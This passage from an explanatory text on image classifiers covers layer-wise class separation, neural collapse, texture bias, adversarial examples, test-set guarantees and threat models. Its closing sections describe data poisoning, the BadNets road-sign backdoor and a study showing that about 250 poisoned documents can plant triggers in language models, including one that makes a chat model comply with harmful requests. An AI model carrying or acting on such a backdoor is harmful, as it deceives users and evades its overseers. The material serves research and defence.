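| Blocks | Feature maps | Probe error after first block of group | Probe error after last block of group |
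|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The decline is almost perfectly steady, even though the training loss measures separation only at the network's output. A layer cannot add information about the class that its input lacked, so the network must be rearranging the information in the pixels into a form that a linear classifier can use.

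The size of the decline is harder to interpret because probes on later layers had more numbers to work with. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each feature map to a single number, which at the input would leave only three numbers, one per colour. This must explain some of the improvement, but not all of it, because the error also fell from 77 to 51 percent between blocks 8 and 13, where every probe had 1,024 numbers.

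A good probe score also does not prove that a layer learned anything. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights reduced the probe error from 8 to 2 percent. And although a probe can show that information is present at a layer, the network may not use that information.

### A regular rate of separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, replaced the probe with a formula. They compared the spread of the examples within each class to the spread of the class averages. If a layer outputs one number per picture, their measure D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between class averages. Suppose two stop signs give 1 and 3, and two no-entry signs give 5 and 7. The variance within each class is 1, the variance between the averages 2 and 6 is 4, and D is 0.25. If the next layer moves the four outputs to 1.5,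 2.5, 5.5 and 6.5, D falls to 0.06. For longer lists of numbers, the formula uses matrices instead:

D = Tr(SS_w · SS_b⁺)

where SS_w and SS_b describe the spread within and between classes, SS_b⁺ is a generalised inverse, and Tr adds up the diagonal.

He and Su found that, in fully trained networks, every layer reduces D by about the same factor ρ, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρˡ · D₀

They trained networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers on small pictures of clothing with three different optimisation methods. In all nine cases the logarithm of D fell almost linearly with depth, with correlations between −0.997 and −1.000. For one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers.

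The regularity appears only under certain conditions, so "law" seems too strong a word for it. In the 20-layer network it emerged after about 100 passes through the training set, and early in training the lower layers improved faster than the upper ones. It did not appear when He and Su left out *batch normalisation*, a common step that rescales the values inside a network during training, or in BERT, a transformer for text. In residual networks such as ResNet it held from block to block but not from layer to layer. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) explains some of this variation. The layers contribute equally to separating the classes only at certain combinations of nonlinearity and random noise in training. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the deep layers do most of the separating, and adding noise shifts more of it to the early layers.

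He and Su conclude that a few neurons in one layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, because every layer makes a small and equal contribution. This conclusion and the circuits work can both be right, despite the tension between them, because a curve detector can really detect curves and still contribute very little to separating stop signs from no-entry signs.

### Neural collapse in the last layer

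The last layer before the scores shows a more extreme pattern. Developers often continue training after the network classifies every training picture correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 models of three architectures on seven image collections and tracked this phase. They report four changes, which they together call *neural collapse*.

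The last-layer outputs for all training pictures of a class converge to a single point, the class average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. The final weights for each class line up with that class's average. As a result, the network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to the picture's last-layer output.

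For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1). Three classes would end up 120 degrees apart, and 43 road-sign classes would end up about 91 degrees apart. The 30 km/h sign would be no closer to the 50 km/h sign than to the stop sign, even though the two speed-limit signs differ by one digit.

Real classifiers confuse similar signs more often, which indicates that the result applies narrowly. Papyan and colleagues measured the convergence of the averages on training pictures, using classes of equal size, unlike those in the German benchmark. A network that has memorised random labels must also have separated its training pictures, so separating them neatly doesn't prove that a network has learned anything useful. He and Su's measure has the same weakness because they also calculated it on training data.

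Training past zero error improved test accuracy in most cases, but only slightly. The median gain over the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture was 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell for two of the three architectures, in one case from 65.04 to 62.38 percent.

Other work also suggests that more separation is not always better. *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, 2023) argues that too much separation can lead to overfitting, because features that hold for new pictures require some overlap between classes. The more recent *On the Importance of Separation and Labelling on the Hypersphere* reports experiments with deliberately bad target points for the classes. Linear classifiers could still separate the classes equally well on average, as long as the network had enough freedom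 to preserve the structure of the input data. The symmetrical arrangement may therefore be a by-product of standard training rather than something a good classifier needs.

### Texture and shape

Measures of separation also don't show which properties of a picture produce the separation. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, made by an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another. The four networks in the experiment had classified all the source pictures correctly. People and networks then chose one of 16 categories for each picture, which the people saw for 300 milliseconds.

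The percentages in the table are based only on answers that matched one of the two cues. Both people and networks found a substantial share of the pictures hard to recognise at all.

| Classifier | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the architecture in which Olah and colleagues found detectors for curves and for dog heads facing left and right. A network can evidently compute shape features and still give them less weight than texture when the two conflict. The familiar account of edges, parts and objects describes features that exist, but it is a poor guide to which ones determine the classification.

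Texture may be enough to classify ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that can only combine evidence from small patches and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9 percent for ResNet-50.

They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch-based network reached only 10.0 percent accuracy when trained and tested on this version, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0 percent. ResNet-50 now classified the pictures with conflicting cues by shape 81 percent of the time. It was also more robust to most kinds of distortion, though not to blur. The architecture had not changed, so the preference for texture came at least partly from the training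 data.

Greater depth alone did not remove the preference, since ResNet-152, with three times as many layers as ResNet-50, gave similar results. But all these networks were trained on ImageNet, and the preference changes with the training pictures. The percentages may therefore not hold for newer models such as CLIP, which were trained on much larger and more varied collections. A network trained only on road signs would probably differ too, because signs have similar surfaces and their classes differ in outline, colour and symbol.

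### How a small change grows

The multiplying and adding that detects an edge can also enlarge a change too small for a person to notice. On a patch with a faint edge, where the columns have brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the edge filter's output is 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. Darkening the three left pixels and brightening the three right pixels by 0.1 each doubles the output to 1.2, though the changes add up to only 13 percent of the patch's total brightness. If three of the six changes raised the output and three lowered it, they would cancel, and the output would stay at 0.6. An attacker can use the gradient with respect to the picture to choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel so that the effects don't cancel.

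Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, came across this growth while training two networks to remove alterations from pictures before classification. One, an autoencoder, compresses the picture and rebuilds it, which loses fine detail. The other, a U-net, has extra connections that preserve detail. The table shows the results on ImageNet pictures altered to fool the classifier, Inception V3, with alterations kept within the larger of the two size limits they tested.

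| Cleaning | Average pixel difference from the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-net removed more than 60 percent of the pixel difference, but accuracy did not improve. Accuracy was higher with the autoencoder, even though it left a much larger difference, perhaps because the detail it lost included the part of the alteration that caused the errors. The autoencoder also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.7 to 58.3 percent.

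To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared what each layer of the classifier output for an altered picture and for the original. At layer l they calculated the relative difference

E_l = ‖f_l(altered) − f_l(original)‖ / ‖f_l(original)‖

where f_l is the layer's output and ‖·‖ measures its size. They report that the small remainder left by the U-net grows progressively through the network until it is large enough in the top layers to change the answer. They call this the *error amplification effect*. Their remedy was to train the U-net to make these late outputs match those of the original picture, instead of the pixels.

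The effect depends on how closely the alteration is fitted to the network. When Liao and colleagues used pictures altered to fool a different network, cleaning them with the ordinary U-net raised accuracy from 41.0 to 55.7 percent. The alteration that remained apparently did less harm when the attacker had not fitted it to this classifier's weights.

There is little later evidence that an alteration to the input grows through the layers. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reproduces an example in which the alteration is invisible in the picture but obvious in the feature maps. This single example illustrates the effect well but can't show how common it is.

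Networks don't amplify every change. When Zeiler and Fergus shifted and rescaled five pictures by small amounts, the first layer's features changed a lot, but those near the top changed much less. Pooling reduces the effect of small shifts, and the network had trained on many differently cropped copies of each picture. Ordinary training doesn't include copies altered the way an attacker would alter them. A network can therefore separate its training pictures better at each successive layer and still amplify an alteration that none of them contains.

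Training for longer seems to make networks slightly harder to fool. Papyan and colleagues attacked 100 test pictures for each combination of dataset and architecture and measured the smallest alteration that changed the network's answer, relative to the size of the picture. This measure rose by a median of 0.025 between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch of training. The mean increase was 0.245, so a few combinations must have improved far more than the rest.

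## Testing on unseen examples and what the score guarantees

A network that has memorised random labels can label every training picture correctly and still do no better than chance on new pictures. Developers therefore measure a classifier on the test set, which they kept out of every earlier decision. They freeze the weights, run the classifier once on each test picture, and count how often its answer matches the label.

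The organisers of the German road-sign benchmark shuffled the test pictures so entrants could not work out a sign's class from neighbouring frames. Entrants upload a file of answers to a website, which returns the score.

### Hoeffding's bound

The share of correct answers on the test set is the *measured accuracy*. The *true accuracy* is the probability that the classifier is right about a new picture from the same source. Nobody can observe the true accuracy directly, but with a large test set the measured accuracy is usually close to it, just as the share of heads in many coin tosses is usually close to one half.

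Hoeffding's bound says how close. For n independent test pictures and any margin t,

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin for 95 percent probability, t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). The road-sign test set has 12,630 pictures, so t = √(3.689 / 25,260), or about 0.012. With at least 95 percent probability, the measured accuracy is therefore within about 1.2 percentage points of the true accuracy on pictures from the same source. Halving the margin would take four times as many pictures.

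The formula does not include the number of classes or weights, so the margin is the same for a linear classifier and a network with 1.5 million weights. The formula does not apply to accuracy on the training set, because the weights depend on those pictures.

The bound is also conservative because it has to hold for any true accuracy, whereas scores near 100 percent vary less from one test set to another. The winning committee of networks made about 68 errors on 12,630 pictures. If the pictures are independent, an exact calculation gives a true accuracy between about 99.3 and 99.6 percent.

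### People and networks on the road-sign test

Stallkamp and colleagues also measured how well people classify the test pictures. They divided the pictures among 32 people in random batches of 400 to get an average score. They then had eight people classify the same 500 validation pictures and asked the best of them to classify the entire test set over several sessions. The table adds the top entry from the benchmark's official list, GTSRB's *Results*. That entry is a network with components that learn to shift, rotate or rescale the picture before later layers process it.

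| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Errors in 12,630 pictures (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with three spatial transformers | 99.71 | 37 |
| Winning committee of 2011 | 99.46 | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22 | 99 |
| Average person | 98.84 | 147 |
| Single convolutional network | 98.31 | 213 |

The committee beat the best person by 0.24 points, much less than the Hoeffding margin. Stallkamp and colleagues compared the two with McNemar's test, which uses only the pictures that exactly one of them got right. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4 percent of the time if the two were equally good and the pictures were independent.

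The two also made different kinds of errors. More than 70 percent of the person's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly in small pictures with illegible digits. The committee did better on speed limits, getting 99.47 percent right compared with the person's 98.32 percent. But the person got every sign with a unique shape right, while the committee got 99.22 percent of them. A different mix of signs could therefore reverse the ranking.

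### Conditions for the guarantee

The 1.2-point margin requires independent draws, an unchanged source, and a test set that nobody used to choose the classifier.

As the overexposed right-of-way sign showed, the road-sign pictures are not independent draws. The test pictures show only 421 physical signs. Treating each sign as a single draw widens the bound's margin from 1.2 to 6.6 points. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, because the best classifiers make no errors on most signs, but the bound can't guarantee that. The comparison between the committee and the best person also assumes independent pictures, so the 1.4 percent figure probably overstates how certain that result is.

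The examples all came from a single camera on German roads by day, so the score does not limit how high the same classifier's error rate could be at night or in snow.

Choosing a classifier by its test score also weakens the guarantee, though only slightly if the developer lists the candidates in advance. For k candidates, the 40 in the formula becomes 40k. With 20 candidates, the margin that holds for all of them at once is 1.6 points, and with 1,000 it is 2.0. The formula does not apply if the developer looks at the scores, designs a new model in response and tests it on the same pictures, because the new model depends on the test set.

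The single convolutional network in the table may be an example. *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (LeCun, 2011) reports that it scored 98.97 percent in the first stage of the competition, which used a different set of pictures. The team then enlarged the network, removed colour from the pictures and reached 99.17 percent. Their entry scored 98.31 percent on the final test set. The final pictures don't seem to have been harder for people, who averaged 98.81 percent in the first stage and 98.84 in the second. The team may have fitted its design to the first set, but chance could also explain the drop, because each set contained so few physical signs.

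### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test pictures for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether the scores held on new pictures. Their earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), covered only CIFAR-10 and found that scores dropped by 4 to 10 points.

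They repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took candidate pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and showed them to crowd workers in grids of 48 with nearly the original instructions. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who agreed that it showed its class. The researchers then chose ten pictures per class, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original validation set. The new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000 pictures.

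Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Pyramid network, CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
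| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| Random features, CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by at most about one point, at 95 percent confidence. Recht and colleagues also doubt that years of tuning on the old test pictures caused the drops. Such tuning should have made gains on the old pictures carry over only partly to the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers concede that tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which this comparison would not reveal.

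That leaves a difference in the pictures themselves. Recht and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model, which they don't claim is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Harder pictures raise μ and so lower every classifier's z. For ResNet-152, z fell from 0.78 to 0.44. Subtracting the same 0.34 from the other models' values predicts 72.8 percent for PNASNet and 42.9 for AlexNet, both close to the measured figures. A single change in difficulty therefore accounts for most of the pattern.

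### How much harder the new pictures were

Small differences in how the test pictures are chosen have a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates. When they took only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 to 3.2 points. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

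*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that matching pictures by selection frequency made the new test set harder. With about ten workers per picture, a selection frequency is only a rough estimate. Most Flickr candidates are worse than the pictures in ImageNet, which had already passed a selection. A Flickr candidate selected by eight of ten workers is therefore more likely to have reached that score by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same score. In a simplified model with made-up but reasonable numbers, about 29 percent of a matched set would resemble the unfiltered candidates.

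Engstrom and colleagues tested this by showing each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original pictures and 80.7 percent for the new ones, although the first measurement had been slightly higher for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimate that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained.

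Wrong labels may also explain part of the drop. Recht and colleagues reviewed the new pictures by hand and removed incorrect ones, but Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 are still mislabelled. They looked at pictures on which two very different recent models agreed, and found that the label differed from the models' answer more than twice as often in the new set as in the original. The estimate assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets. It can't simply be added to the correction for selection frequency, because workers tend not to select mislabelled pictures.

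The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that classifiers are fragile than it first seemed. It is still good evidence against relying on the same-distribution assumption, because even a team that had the original instructions and tried to copy the source collected noticeably harder pictures.

### Distorted pictures and recent models

Other benchmarks change the pictures on purpose. For a long time the standard one was ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, artificial weather and similar damage to ImageNet pictures. For models trained on ImageNet, the damaged pictures were a real shift from their training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that this is no longer true for models trained on huge web collections, which already contain many blurred and noisy pictures.

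Their replacement uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers cut from other pictures, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares. Each distortion has five strengths, and the test has 273 pictures for each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people, who viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

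| Classifier | Undistorted ImageNet, 1,000 classes | LAION-C, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large vision transformer | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H, pretrained on web pictures | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 50.2 |
| Best person | not tested | 55.2 |
| Average person | not tested | 47.0 |

Comparing the two columns understates the drop because they use different numbers of classes. On undistorted pictures with the same 16 classes, ViT-H scored 99.8 percent. After further training on the same six distortions, it averaged about 88 percent, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to do much better than 57.3 percent. Developers can thus prepare a classifier for almost any shift they foresee, but this preparation does not help with shifts they haven't thought of.

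The best models now match or beat people on this test, though people were far ahead a few years earlier. The models seem to do the task differently. Their largest lead is on pictures where stickers or shapes hide most of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the remaining background. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer general-purpose models may well score higher.

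A milder shift still lowers the accuracy of models from 2026. Volkov and colleagues marked the ImageNet pictures in which the object is a toy, a drawing or another imitation. GPT-5.4 classified 75.6 percent of these correctly, compared with 77.9 percent of all pictures with one label. EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, fell from 91.5 to 87.3 percent, and EfficientNetV2 fell from 88.8 to 79.0 percent.

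### The average input and the worst input

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call adversarial examples "perhaps the most extreme form" of this sensitivity to shifts. They differ from toys and mosaics in that the attacker chooses the change to suit the classifier. A test score estimates the first of these two quantities, and an attacker exploits the second:

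ordinary error = P(f(x) ≠ y)

error under attack = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one permitted change δ)

The ordinary error is an average over the pictures that the source is likely to produce. A picture counts towards the error under attack if even one permitted change to it causes a mistake, however unlikely that change would be on a real road. (Researchers measure robust accuracy, which is one minus this second error, by attacking the classifier.)

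A classifier can be much less accurate on altered pictures than on the originals. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, altering the pictures cut accuracy from 76.7 to 14.4 percent. *Robustness of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Gokhale, shows a picture that a network classified as "pig" with 91 percent confidence. Adding a faint pattern, which the slide describes as noise but "NOT random", changed the answer to "airliner" with 99 percent confidence.

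Random sampling is very unlikely to find such a pattern. If the attacker may move each of the 6,912 numbers in a road-sign picture up or down by one small fixed step, every picture has 2^6912 altered versions, a number with 2,081 digits. If one in a billion of them fooled the classifier, a tester who tried 12,630 at random would have about one chance in 79,000 of finding any, even though the number of versions that fool it would have more than 2,000 digits. An attacker with access to the weights can use the gradient to search for one instead of guessing at random.

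Even a perfect score would not rule out errors on ordinary pictures. If a classifier got all 12,630 test pictures right, and the pictures were independent, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.024 percent at 95 percent confidence, or about one picture in 4,200. That would be excellent for a driver who meets signs at random, but an attacker who can keep submitting the same picture needs to find only one that the classifier gets wrong.

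Tests with distorted pictures don't measure how well a classifier resists inputs crafted to fool it. The distortions in LAION-C are severe, but they are the same for every classifier, and nobody searches for the version that causes a particular classifier the most errors. Recht and colleagues note that models withstand random changes much better than carefully chosen ones. They also tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist small, deliberately chosen alterations. On the new test pictures, its accuracy dropped by almost exactly the amount expected from the trend for ordinary models, so its resistance to attack didn't help it handle the natural differences between the old and new pictures.

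## Setting out who can attack, and in which phase

A classifier's error rate under attack depends on what the attacker can change. The same network might withstand someone who can brighten a few pixels but fail against someone who can replace the whole picture, or who secretly added examples to its training set. Researchers therefore start from a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and whether the attack takes place during training or use.

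### The parts of a threat model

Vassilev and colleagues call attacks in the training phase *poisoning*, and attempts to cause a wrong answer in the inference phase *evasion*. In poisoning, the attacker alters training examples, their labels, the weights or the training code. In evasion, the attacker has to find an input that produces a wrong answer.

Their taxonomy lists three goals. An attack on *availability* makes the classifier useless to everyone, an attack on *integrity* makes it give wrong answers that suit the attacker, and an attack on *privacy* extracts information about the training data or the weights. An attack on integrity may require a specific wrong answer. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign will probably still slow down, so an attacker who wants it to drive through the junction would try to make it see a speed limit sign instead. A spam filter has only two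 classes, so the spammer benefits from any error on a spam message.

A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and training data. A *black-box* attacker knows almost nothing about it but can often submit inputs and see the answers, sometimes with confidence scores. Many attackers are somewhere in between and can learn more as they go. Researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training their own model and using what they learned from it against the real system.

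The permitted changes vary most from case to case. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts them by what the attacker has to preserve. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or reframe the picture as much as viewers will tolerate. A person in disguise only has to look unsuspicious, because the guard has never seen the undisguised face. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can show it anything. Most research uses a much stricter rule. The attacker receives a random test picture and may change it only within a *perturbation budget*, written ε, the largest change allowed under a stated measure of size.

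Whether an attack makes sense often depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails, though the NIST taxonomy has no separate heading for this. A spammer loses almost nothing when a message is blocked, but a social media site may ban someone after one forbidden upload, which rules out attacks that need hundreds of attempts.

The table describes a plausible attacker for each of three systems.

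| | Road-sign classifier | Spam filter | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop sign classified as a speed limit | Spam classified as wanted mail | Harmful file classified as harmless |
| Way into the training phase | Supplying pictures or a pretrained network | Sending mail that the filter later trains on | Submitting files to a shared scanning service |
| Knowledge | Up to white-box, for someone who buys the car and reads out the weights | Whether test messages arrive | Answers from a purchased copy of the detector |
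| Permitted changes at inference | Anything on or near the sign that nobody removes in time | Any message that still delivers the advertisement | Any file that still runs and does its damage |
| Cost | A visit to the junction and the risk of arrest | Almost nothing per message | Programming time |

Malware is very different from pictures because an altered file must still run. Any list of 6,912 pixel values is a valid picture, but changing a random byte in a program may stop it from working. Detectors often work from measurements of a file or network traffic, and these measurements depend on one another. Suppose a detector receives the number of packets in a connection, their average size and the total number of bytes. If a connection has 10 packets averaging 500 bytes, the total must be 5,000. An attack designed for pictures might lower only the total, to 4,000. The detector would accept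 the altered numbers, but no real connection could produce them. Vassilev and colleagues describe two network security studies in which this problem arose and the researchers built attacks that respect such constraints.

### Spam filters, 2004 and 2005

Spam filters had real attackers long before researchers altered pictures to fool deep networks. A common kind of filter learned a weight for each word from mail already labeled as spam or legitimate, then added up the weights of the words in a new message. Suppose such a filter blocks every message that scores above zero. It gives "pills" a weight of 2.0, "discount" 1.0, and "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday" −1.2 each. An advertisement for discount pills scores 3.0 and is blocked. If the spammer adds the other three words at the bottom, the message scores −0.6 and gets through, and the recipient can still read the advertisement.

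The spammer doesn't need to know the filter's weights. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that an attacker could train a second filter to learn which added words got a message past the first.

Later that year, Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the changes with the lowest total penalty that get it through. The designer of the filter works out those changes in advance and adjusts the filter to catch the altered messages. The calculation requires both sides to know a great deal about each other. Lowd and Meek dropped that requirement in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker can only submit test messages and see whether they pass. They showed that, for linear filters like the one above, this attacker can use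 a manageable number of tests to find a message that passes with close to the lowest possible penalty. Vassilev and colleagues count both papers among the early demonstrations of adversarial examples, years before the first ones for deep networks in 2013.

The game also depends on who moves first. If spammers do, the designer can collect their messages and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues praise a filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed against spammers who deliberately misspelled telltale words. The filter still made errors, but it addressed something spammers were already doing. If the designer moves first, the classifier has to withstand whatever attackers invent later. Carmakers are closer to this position, because they sell cars with a frozen classifier and may take a long time to replace it.

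### Poisoning the training data

Spam filters have to keep learning because spam changes, so attackers can influence the training phase. In a 2008 attack, Nelson and colleagues sent spam containing long lists of words from ordinary mail. After training on these messages as spam, the filter counted the ordinary words as evidence of spam and began to block wanted mail. In the example above, the weight of "meeting" would rise from −1.2 towards zero and then above it. The attacker's aim is to make people switch the filter off.

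Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, but they list a few documented cases. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam filter so that other malicious mail would get through. Others submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a shared service for scanning files, which caused that family to be misclassified. In the same period, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after less than 24 hours of learning from users on Twitter. All three systems kept training on material from strangers after release. A road-sign classifier with frozen weights doesn't have this weakness, but an attacker could still poison the pictures its developers collect for training.

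Poisoning is easiest for an attacker who also controls the labels. To make a classifier misread one particular stop sign, the attacker may only need to add several pictures of that sign labelled as a speed limit. Often, however, someone else assigns the labels, as with VirusTotal, whose labels come from antivirus programs. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker changes only the inputs, and every label looks right to a person. One method slightly alters correctly labelled pictures of speed limit signs until the network's late layers represent them much like the targeted stop sign. Training on these pictures then moves the decision boundary so that the stop sign falls on the speed limit side.

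### A backdoor in a road-sign classifier

A *backdoor* causes errors only when the input contains a *trigger* chosen by the attacker. The attacker therefore needs access to both phases, to plant the backdoor in training and to present the trigger at inference. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with road signs. It assumes that a customer pays an outside company to train a network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on the customer's private held-out pictures. The company is the attacker, and it may change anything about the training but not the architecture, which the customer has specified.

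Gu and colleagues used 8,612 pictures of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied pictures of stop signs, pasted an image scaled to about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". Then they trained a standard network on the original pictures and the altered copies. They did this with three different trigger images. The table shows the results in percent.

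| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs, all classes | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0 | 88.3 | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The customer's check would probably not have caught the yellow square or the flower, because overall accuracy hardly changed. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped by 4 to 12 points, so a customer who checked each class separately and knew what an honestly trained network could achieve might have become suspicious.

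Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a trigger added to images by computer can also work as a physical object. The attacker can choose any sticker, unlike someone who has to calculate a pattern that fools an honestly trained network.

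A backdoor is in effect a shortcut planted by the attacker. In the altered copies, a stop sign with a yellow square is always labeled "speed limit", while the customer's held-out pictures contain no such squares. In a related experiment, a network trained to give random wrong answers for signs with the yellow square classified only 1.3 percent of them correctly. A network trained without the backdoor classified 82.0 percent of them correctly, so the square itself hid little of the sign.

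In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. This explains why the backdoor can survive some retraining. Developers often download a trained network, keep its convolutional layers and retrain only the later layers for a new task. Gu and colleagues did this with Swedish signs, using only clean pictures.

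| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Clean signs (%) | Signs with the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| From a backdoored network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| From a backdoored network, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |

The backdoor became weaker in its new task. It reduced accuracy but no longer produced one chosen error almost every time. To strengthen it, the attacker had to multiply the weights leading into the trigger neurons, which also lowered accuracy on clean signs.

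### How many poisoned examples are enough

How realistic poisoning is depends heavily on the share of training data an attacker must control. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor worked when 10 percent of the training pictures contained the trigger. A dishonest trainer can easily arrange that, but someone who can only publish web pages can't supply 10 percent of a collection with billions of words.

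*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extensive test of this question. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch. These models generate text and have no fixed list of classes. They had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random words and word fragments. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

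The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's, about 22 times as much. If success depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse when the trigger was present. In that experiment, they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

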